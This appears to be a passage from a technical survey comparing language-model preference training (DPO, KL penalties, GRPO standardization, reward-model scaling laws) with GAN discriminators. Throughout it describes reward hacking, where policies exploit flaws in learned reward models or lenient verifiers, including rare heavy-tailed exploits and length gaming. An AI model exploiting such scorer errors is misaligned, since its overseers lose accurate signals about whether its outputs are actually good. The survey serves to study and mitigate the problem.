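In the two-response example, a perfect reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.10. Suppose the reference policy writes A 20% of the time, so the odds of A against B are 1 to 4. With β = 1, the reward triples the odds to 3 to 4, and A's share becomes 0.43. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the original odds by nine, and A's share becomes 0.69. As β approaches 0, A's share approaches 1.

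### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to remove the separate reward model. The formula that gives the best policy for a reward also gives the reward for which a policy is best. Any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses' rewards, and the difficult term β log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives

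$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training now changes only the policy's weights. In the example with β = 1, the best policy writes A 43% of the time. A's probability is now 2.14 times what it was before training, and B's is 0.71 times what it was. The logarithms of these two factors differ by 1.10, exactly the lead that the raters' choices imply.

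Each DPO step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy implies the same preferences, so the method loses no generality. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

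DPO is hard to reconcile with viewing preference training as a contest between two networks. It has the same objective and ideal solution as the standard pipeline, but no separate reward model to freeze, retrain or balance against the policy.

### Where a co-trained discriminator leads

The reward from a co-trained discriminator changes whenever the policy does. Its ideal score is log(p/π) plus a constant, where p is the distribution of the demonstrations and π is the policy. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) uses a classifier to estimate this ratio because estimating the two probabilities separately accumulates errors.

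Training can settle only at a policy that is already the best response to its own discriminator. To find it, put the ideal score into the formula for the best policy:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Multiplying both sides by π(y)^{1/β} collects the policy on the left, and raising everything to the power β/(1 + β) gives

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

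The result is a weighted geometric average of the demonstration distribution p and the reference policy π_ref. It minimizes KL(π‖p) + β KL(π‖π_ref), so a larger β moves it away from the demonstrations and closer to the reference policy.

The table gives A's share when the experts write A 80% of the time and the reference policy writes it 20%. The last column is for a discriminator trained against the reference policy and then frozen.

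| β | Preference reward | Co-trained discriminator | Frozen discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

With a weak penalty, the preference reward trains the policy to write only A, while the co-trained discriminator trains it to match the experts' mixture. With the frozen discriminator, the policy matches that mixture at β = 1 and overshoots it at lower β. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) uses the β = 1 result to correct flow-matching models, which generate samples by gradually transforming noise. Its discriminator takes only features from a pretrained network as input, because otherwise it could separate the two sources by irrelevant artifacts.

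The exact mixture depends on how developers turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Wiliński and colleagues reward log D instead of the log ratio. With an ideal discriminator and β = 1, this choice lowers A's share at the fixed point from 0.50 to 0.40. With either reward, A's share approaches 0.80 as the penalty approaches zero.

Training may also fail to reach the fixed point. Suppose β = 1 and developers train the policy to completion after every discriminator update. The first discriminator scores A 2.77 higher than the other answer, so the policy moves from 20% A to 80%. The updated discriminator then scores both answers equally, which leaves only the KL penalty, so the policy returns to 20% and the cycle repeats forever. With β = 0.5, the swings grow, from 20% to 98% and then to 0.1%. Alternating small updates to the two networks avoids the problem, so this GAN practice still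 matters here. With a fixed reward, training to completion reaches the best policy for that reward and stays there.

### Which part preserves variety

With a preference reward, the reference policy and the KL penalty keep the responses varied. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one purpose of the penalty. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a large penalty weight β keeps diversity close to that of the reference policy but limits the gains in reward.

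The best policy also preserves the reference policy's variety among responses with equal rewards. The factor exp(r/β) multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so their relative frequency stays the same, whether or not it is useful. If the reference policy gives one answer nine times in ten and an equally rewarded answer once in ten, the best policy still favors the first by nine to one, at any positive β.

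Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. In theory, training should raise the share of answers that are accepted without changing the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. They tested this with a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, where the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones, averaged over problems. After policy-gradient training, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16.0% when all the problems shared one.

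The second figure varied a lot between runs, but the first clearly departs from the formula. Because the model uses the same weights for all the problems, an update for one also changes its answers to others. A wrong answer that is accepted on only one problem loses probability when it is rejected on the other 63.

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary policy gradient can also destroy variety between equally good answers. Li and colleagues show that, even when problems don't share weights, the more common of two equally rewarded answers becomes increasingly likely relative to the other as long as some responses still fail.

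A co-trained discriminator can preserve variety without a KL penalty, but only the variety present in the demonstrations, and only if its training keeps pace with the policy's. GAN engineers who see a generator lose variety can therefore reasonably look for a fault in the discriminator. In preference training, developers should first check the strength of the KL penalty and the variety of the reference policy's outputs.

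### Measuring how far a policy can move

The formulas assume an accurate scorer. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when the scorer is a flawed reward model and the policy keeps moving away from its starting point. They used GPT-3 models in the InstructGPT setting. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores are called gold scores. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from it.

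They optimized against each learned reward model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest score. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Here a and b stand for the fitted constants, because β is already used for the KL penalty.

| Method | Gold score | Distance at which it peaks |
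|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b log d) | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
| Best-of-n | d(a − bd) | d = a/(2b) |

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them, so the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization under different methods.

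Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and later. In GANs, by contrast, a stronger discriminator can leave the generator with nothing to learn from. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between learned and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes, but they found no sign that a larger policy overpowers the reward model.

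They also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, a penalty raised the learned score but not the gold score. It made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would have done. They warned that this finding might depend on their settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, so even the runs without a penalty had some limit on their movement.

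To estimate the benefit of collecting new human feedback, they divided the distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69bd, and gaining another 0.69bd takes four stages in total. Each new reward model helps, but less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same diminishing gains when developers repeatedly retrain reward models on new human feedback.

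### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. A fixed set of comparisons with gaps or errors is therefore enough to cause overoptimization, even without a separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

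Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data changes their curve. Aouad and colleagues addressed this with a simplified model in which the possible responses have independent, normally distributed qualities. The best of m such responses is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so it can support only a limited gain, even with a perfect learning method. Moving a KL divergence of K away from the start sets a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

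$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

They checked the formula with learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model that again stood in for human raters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy, not PPO.

The formula suggests that developers should match how far the policy may move to the amount of preference data, which is a different balance from the one GAN engineers look for. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, since the natural log of 10 is about 2.3. A policy that moves less than the data support misses possible gains, and one that moves further risks overoptimization.

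Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, limit the damage by bringing an adversary back into preference training. Their method, AdvPO, considers a whole set of reward functions that are plausible given the human comparisons. It trains the policy to do well under the least favorable of them:

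$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{ref. responses}}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

C is the set of plausible reward functions, and the reference responses are acceptable answers from people or from the starting model. The first two terms closely resemble Dai and colleagues' GAN objective, because the adversary tries to score the reference responses above the policy's. But human comparisons limit the adversary, so it can't give a response a low score just for being recognizable as the policy's work. It can lower the score of a response unlike any that raters have seen, but it has little room to lower the score of one whose quality the comparisons have already settled.

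### When a KL penalty cannot help

Gao and colleagues observed that random error alone need not cause overoptimization. If the learned score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of learned score brings half a point of quality, so quality still rises, but more slowly. They attributed the decline in quality in their experiments mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data.

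*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the result changes when extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If a reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily small.

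To see why, suppose a policy raises its average score by 10 by occasionally writing a response that scores at least t, which it must do with probability 10/t. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for two distributions of scores under the starting policy.

| Score t | How often the new policy writes such a response | KL cost if the chance of exceeding t was 1/t² | KL cost if it was e^(−t) |
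|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can make its exploits rarer and more extreme until they add almost nothing to the KL penalty. Almost all of its responses stay the same, so their true quality hardly improves. In the light-tailed case, making exploits rarer and more extreme does not bring the penalty close to zero.

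Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. A reward model that overvalues length, for example, makes errors that depend on the response.

They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random token sequences and for ordinary model responses mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so the sequence would be a very poor exploit. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them, and capping the reward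 rules them out.

An ideal frozen discriminator cannot have this problem. Its reward is log(p/π_ref), so the average of exp(reward) over the reference policy's responses is the sum of p over those responses, which is at most 1. The probability that one of these responses has a reward above t is therefore at most e^(−t), so the reward has a light upper tail. The average reward of any new policy also cannot exceed its KL divergence from the reference policy. A trained discriminator can still break this limit through its errors, as PARED's did when it kept rewarding extra length.

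### Recipes without the penalty

Without the KL penalty, a policy would be as free to change during training as a GAN's generator. Whether developers drop the penalty depends mostly on the kind of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical when a policy trains against a learned reward model, because the policy could otherwise exploit the model's errors.

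Recent training recipes for mathematics and reasoning often leave out the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve the result. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two more examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models with plain PPO and rule-based rewards, and Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a GRPO-style method, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

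Recipes that drop the KL penalty weaken the contrast with GANs less than they seem to. A program that checks a final answer applies the same rule however far the policy moves from its starting point, whereas a learned reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses. So recipes have mostly dropped the penalty where the scorer is least like a discriminator. Their policies also still start from pretrained models, which produce the correct answers that training can reinforce.

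Ackermann and colleagues looked for a replacement that would also work with learned rewards. One option is to reset the reference policy to a newer copy of the policy during training. In the ideal case, two rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r). In the two-response example, A's share rises from 0.20 to 0.43 and then to 0.69. Resets let the policy move further from its starting point, but Ackermann and colleagues found that they also led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

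Their main proposal, gradient regularization, penalizes the squared length of the policy gradient, whereas gradient penalties in GANs act on the discriminator. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a slight change to the response loses most of the score. Avoiding large gradients steers training towards flatter regions. The method beat a KL penalty in their experiments with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges.

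The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it covers only errors that form sharp peaks in the learned reward. If raters find a false claim convincing however the policy words it, the learned reward can be high and flat around that claim, and gradient regularization would not push the policy away from it.

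## Learning from sampled text instead of backpropagation

A GAN's generator gets much more information from a score than a language model does. The generator receives the score's derivative with respect to every pixel of its image, while the language model usually receives one number for a whole response.

### Two update rules

A generator with weights θ turns noise z into an image x = G_θ(z). The technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026) writes its gradient as a product:

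$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[D(G_\theta(z))] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\nabla_x D(x)\big|_{x = G_\theta(z)} \times \nabla_\theta G_\theta(z)\Big]$$

The first factor is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to each color value in the image, and the second is how each color value changes when the generator's weights change. For an image with 12,288 color values, the first factor contains 12,288 numbers.

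A language model cannot use this rule, because a token is a choice from a list. A small change to the weights makes "cat" slightly more likely than before, but the word in the sampled response either stays the same or switches completely. The probability of each response does vary smoothly, though, and so does the average score:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

The score r(y) of a given response does not depend on θ, so the derivative is the sum of r(y)∇π_θ(y) over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum, but substituting ∇π = π∇log π turns it into an average over the policy's own responses:

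$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The policy gradient method samples responses from the model, multiplies each response's score by the direction in weight space that would make that response more likely, and moves the weights along the average. The scorer could be a neural network, a program or a person assigning grades, because the formula never differentiates the scorer.

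In the two-response example, let a single weight set the log-odds of A, and let the policy produce A 20% of the time. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. If A scores 1.10 and B scores 0, a sample of A gives an update of 0.88 and a sample of B gives 0, for an average of 0.176. Adding 10 to both scores changes these updates to 8.88 and −2. The average is still 0.176, but individual updates are now much further from it. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average score, which reduces this noise without changing the average update.

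Developers can restore a derivative by replacing each word with a blend of words weighted by their probabilities. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between this relaxation, which is biased but less noisy, and a policy gradient, which is unbiased but noisy.

None of this depends on what the scorer's labels mean. GAIL and GAD both use policy gradients with a discriminator. *Adversarial Advantage Actor-Critic Model for Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) did the same to train an agent to book movie tickets. The agent chose dialogue acts, such as asking for a date, rather than writing free text. The discriminator compared these choices with those in 50 successful dialogues from a pretrained agent and supplied a reward in addition to the one for task success. In simulated conversations,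 the agent succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% without the discriminator.

Some reward models do pass derivatives to the model they train. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) studies methods such as ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, which train image models by backpropagating through reward models fitted to human preferences.

| | Backpropagation through the scorer | Policy gradient |
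|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Image GANs | GAIL, the ticket-booking agent, GAD |
| Preference labels | ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | InstructGPT |

The update rule therefore separates a language model's reward model from a GAN discriminator, but not from an imitation discriminator.

### Which errors the policy can find

A policy gradient can reinforce a response only if the policy generates it. A run of 2,400 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, produces about 4.9 million responses. If a flaw that the reward model scores very highly appears in one response in a million, the run should produce it about five times. If the flaw appears in one response in a billion, there is a 99.5% chance that the run never produces it.

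These figures assume that the flaw's probability stays constant, but training can raise it gradually. Suppose the one-in-a-million flaw combines five unusual features, each present in one response in 16. If only the full combination raises the score, the run contains about five useful examples. If each feature also raises the score by itself, the policy can learn the five separately, from about 307,000 examples of each. Length is easy to exploit for the same reason. Some responses in every batch are longer than others, so a policy can reach 1,300 tokens in small steps even if it would never have written an answer that long at the start.

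An error can even become more common before the policy has sampled it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Accepted errors become more common relative to correct responses when

$$(s_{\text{error}} - s_{\text{correct}}) \cdot (s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) + q\,\|s_{\text{error}} - s_{\text{correct}}\|^2 > 0$$

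Each s is the direction in weight space that makes that group of responses more likely, and q is the share of accepted responses that are errors. The second term is the errors' contribution to the reward gradient, which is tiny while errors are rare. The first term does not contain q, so it does not shrink when errors are rare. If rejected answers average 200 tokens, correct ones 300 and accepted errors 600, an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also favor longer answers, and the accepted errors are the longest.

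Moya and colleagues analyze the exact gradient, as if the policy drew infinitely many samples, so their condition doesn't account for the chance that a rare error is never sampled. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

With backpropagation, a generator can move toward a flaw in the discriminator before any of its samples contains that flaw. Suppose an image has 12,288 color values ranging from 0 to 1, and the derivative of the discriminator's score with respect to each value is either 0.01 or -0.01. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds about 1.23, while moving every value by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.011. A viewer would hardly notice either change, but the first has over 100 times the effect, and the derivative gives its direction. A generator cannot follow that direction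 exactly, since it can only make changes that its weights allow, but the derivative gives it information that a text policy would have to gather by trial and error.

### Standardized rewards

GRPO, the policy-gradient algorithm in GAD and many recent recipes, does not use the score directly. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and standardizes their scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

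GAD applies this formula to the discriminator's scores and multiplies each response's gradient by A_i instead of r_i. The mean serves as an ordinary baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score in the group by 1,000 leaves A_i unchanged.

The effect is clearest when the scores are nearly equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the case of eight responses where seven have the same score and one is slightly higher. The higher one gets 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the gap was 5 points or 0.001. With only two responses, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, standardization keeps nothing but the sign of the difference. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, so gaps far below that constant do lose their influence.)

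When an image generator's discriminator is nearly flat, the slopes are close to zero and the generator barely changes. Under GRPO, a nearly flat scorer still produces full-sized updates. This can help when a very confident discriminator gives all the policy's responses similar low scores but still ranks them sensibly, but it does harm when the remaining differences are mostly noise.

Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the true quality of a group's responses has a standard deviation of 1 point, noise accounts for about 4% of the variance in their scores. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, noise accounts for about 94%. GRPO gives both groups updates of the same overall size because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Without that division, the second group's update would be about a fifth as large as the first's.

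*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a matching lower bound. For a given amount of reward noise, the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is at least proportional to 1 over the variance of the rewards within the prompt's group, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the remedy of removing the division. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, this improved both the quality and diversity of the responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference.

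Binary rewards help explain that contrast because they limit the effect of dividing by a group's standard deviation. If a verifier scores eight responses 0 or 1, the standard deviation of any mixed group lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. Learned scores have no such limit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as what separates GRPO from Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyzes another option, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch so that groups with small differences get small updates.

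Standardization also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because the GRPO objective subtracts the penalty separately. If a group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it multiplies the reward's influence by ten but doesn't change the penalty, as if β were a tenth of its nominal value. The division can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that, in an experiment with a reward for diversity, the division moved the policy's final mix of two answers by up to 0.19.

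To fix GAD's groups with nearly equal scores, Cui and colleagues had to change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not have worked, because GRPO cancels the constant. Reward models can also produce such groups when a policy writes eight versions of nearly the same answer.

### Gradient penalties and spectral normalization

GAN engineers often limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. Several methods push a discriminator towards this property.

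- The WGAN-GP penalty adds λ(‖∇ₓD(x)‖ − 1)² to the discriminator's loss, at random points between real and generated samples.
- The R1 penalty adds a multiple of ‖∇ₓD(x)‖² at real samples.
- Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch a difference between two inputs.

These methods have a clear purpose in a GAN because ∇ₓD is a factor in the generator's update. The policy gradient has no such factor, so if the methods still help in policy-gradient training, they must do so for another reason.

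In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis found that their simulated robots learned well only with a gradient penalty on the discriminator. They argue that the penalty helps the value network, which predicts the total future reward from each situation. If two nearly identical situations drift apart by 10% per step, they are 117 times as far apart after 50 steps, and a reward that changes sharply between them makes the total very hard to predict. The theory applies to any learned reward, not just a discriminator's. *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021), also about imitation learning, extends the argument to the policy, which becomes smoother as well.

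The other possible explanation is that regularization protects against overfitting. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks with seven kinds of discriminator regularization. Spectral normalization did best overall, and gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay came close behind. Dropout and weight decay come from supervised learning and place no explicit limit on how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any regularizer. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay make a network smoother indirectly, so the results do not settle which explanation is right.

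The value-network argument applies poorly to current language-model training. GRPO trains no value network, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, although PPO normally does. Text also lacks the kind of distance measure that makes smoothness desirable in robotics. For example, "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one word but may deserve opposite scores.

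The overfitting argument applies to any scorer, but it gives no reason to choose a gradient penalty over dropout. The results from ScratchGAN, a text GAN trained in 2019, are consistent with this. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues got a substantial improvement from dropout, weight decay and layer normalization on the discriminator, while a Wasserstein loss with an approximate gradient through the text failed.

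Gradient penalties are still used where discriminators supply rewards, for instance in *AMOR* (2025), a method for controlling animated characters. For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a Wasserstein objective as future work. All of this evidence concerns discriminators, so it does not establish that either technique would improve a text reward model trained on human comparisons. An experiment on such a reward model would need dropout and weight decay as baselines.

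### Text GANs before and after pretraining

Researchers tried to train language models as GANs years before GAD. SeqGAN, from 2016, trained its generator by policy gradient, with a discriminator's score as the reward. The discriminator judged only complete sentences, so to score an unfinished one, SeqGAN had the generator complete it several times and averaged the results. SeqGAN first trained the generator on real text with ordinary maximum likelihood, then adversarially. RankGAN, LeakGAN and others soon reported better scores than SeqGAN.

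*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the scores were misleading because most of these projects measured only the quality of sentences. A model that wrote one good sentence over and over would have scored perfectly. Any language model can trade variety for quality by lowering its temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the likeliest words. At temperature 0, the paper's own model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

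One popular benchmark used a small network with random weights as the source of "real" text, so researchers could calculate how likely each generated sentence was. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
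| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Caccia and colleagues then compared models on quality and diversity across a range of temperatures. They built their own text GAN from the best features of earlier ones and gave it 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the ordinary language model. The ordinary model still produced better text at every level of diversity. They attributed this to the difficulty of training a GAN when gradients cannot pass through the text it generates.

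An identity that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues cite makes the difficulty concrete. Let the reward be p(y)/π(y), which an ideal discriminator's output gives as D/(1 − D). The policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of ordinary maximum-likelihood training, so both methods have the same average update here. Maximum likelihood estimates it from real sentences, all of which are informative, whereas the text GAN estimates it from its own samples, and an untrained generator will almost never write a real sentence.

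ScratchGAN nevertheless worked without any maximum-likelihood training. Its discriminator scored every unfinished sentence, so the generator got a reward between −1 and 1 for each word. Very large batches averaged out the noise in the policy gradient and brought the biggest improvement. On news sentences, ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on a measure of distance from real text, against 0.084 for an earlier GAN without pretraining. None of 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed. ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, about the uncertainty of choosing each word from 154 equally likely ones, against 42 for the maximum-likelihood model. On Wikipedia text, ScratchGAN came slightly closer to the real data than the maximum-likelihood model by the distance measure.

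The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) still described text GANs as unstable and very sensitive to their settings, with a discriminator signal that could be too weak to teach fluent language. Pretraining largely solves the problem of the weak signal. GAD, which Ma and colleagues trace back through adversarial imitation to the original GAN, starts with a student that is already fluent. The discriminator only has to guide a choice among eight readable answers, so one score per response is enough for the student to improve.

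Pretraining alone does not explain the difference in results, because SeqGAN's generator was also pretrained, though it was small and had learned from a single dataset. GAD's students and discriminators are general-purpose models with billions of parameters. The criticism of quality-only scores still applies to GAD, because its GPT-4o grades measure only how good an answer is. A fair test would also sample the SeqKD student at lower temperatures to see how much of GAD's lead remains.

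### Image models trained through the reward model

Image generators can learn from preference labels and still be trained by backpropagation. A diffusion model turns noise into an image through a series of small, differentiable denoising steps. A reward model trained on human judgments scores the finished image, and ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate the gradient of that score through the denoising steps to update the diffusion model's weights, while the reward model stays frozen.

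Kim and Sim compare the resulting overoptimization to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a change too small to see can completely alter the output. They measured a reward model's sharpness as the drop in score when each image is changed very slightly in the direction that lowers the score most. While they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT against the reward model HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with the images' scores from two other preference models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All of these quantities changed during training, so the correlations alone do not prove that sharpness caused the scores to fall.

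Their remedy trains the image model on the worst score in a small neighborhood of each image instead of the score itself. To a first approximation,

$$\min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \approx r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

The second term is a penalty on the input gradient, much like the ones in GANs. It is added to the image model's objective instead of the reward model's, so the reward model needs no retraining. The full method also takes the worst case over small changes to the image model's weights. The table shows results on one of two sets of prompts.

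| Training method | HPS (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp is the only method here that lowered another model's score while raising its own reward, and ReFL improved on all three measures by a wide margin. Flattening helped every method, but it also raised the training reward, by 7 points for AlignProp. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better optimization rather than less exploitation. The judges are also reward models, which may share HPSv2's flaws. Kim and Sim added a study with 17 people but acknowledge it was too small to be conclusive.

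Overoptimized images are easy to recognize. *GARDO* (2025) describes extreme color saturation and visual noise. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on human-preference rewards often makes a model repeat the same few styles, colors and templates, and that rewards from automatic checks can cause worse faults, such as missing backgrounds. A KL penalty delayed these faults but did not prevent them. Once runs with and without the penalty had reached similar rewards, their images showed similar faults. Gao and colleagues found much the same for text, where the penalty acted like early stopping.

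The loss of variety looks like mode collapse in a GAN, but, as with text, a frozen preference model is enough to cause it.

Backpropagation's share of the damage is less certain. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) states that reward backpropagation worsens reward exploitation. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) blames sending one reward back to every denoising step, as if all the steps mattered equally, and links this to repetitive structures and lost diversity. Yet the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists artifacts, oversaturated colors and monotonous style in image models trained with GRPO, which never differentiates the reward model. Sampling is enough to find the common flaws in the reward model, though backpropagation can find flaws faster. Measuring the difference would require training the same starting model with each update rule against the same frozen reward model,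 then having human judges compare the outputs at equal reward.

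## How often the scorer is updated, on how much data and at what size

A GAN's discriminator trains at every step, on labels that need no human annotation. A reward model usually trains once, on human judgments, and then stays fixed while the policy trains. Developers could close part of this gap by paying for more comparisons. The rest would remain because the discriminator has to learn to recognize the generator's output, which changes during training, while the preferences a reward model has to learn don't change with the policy.

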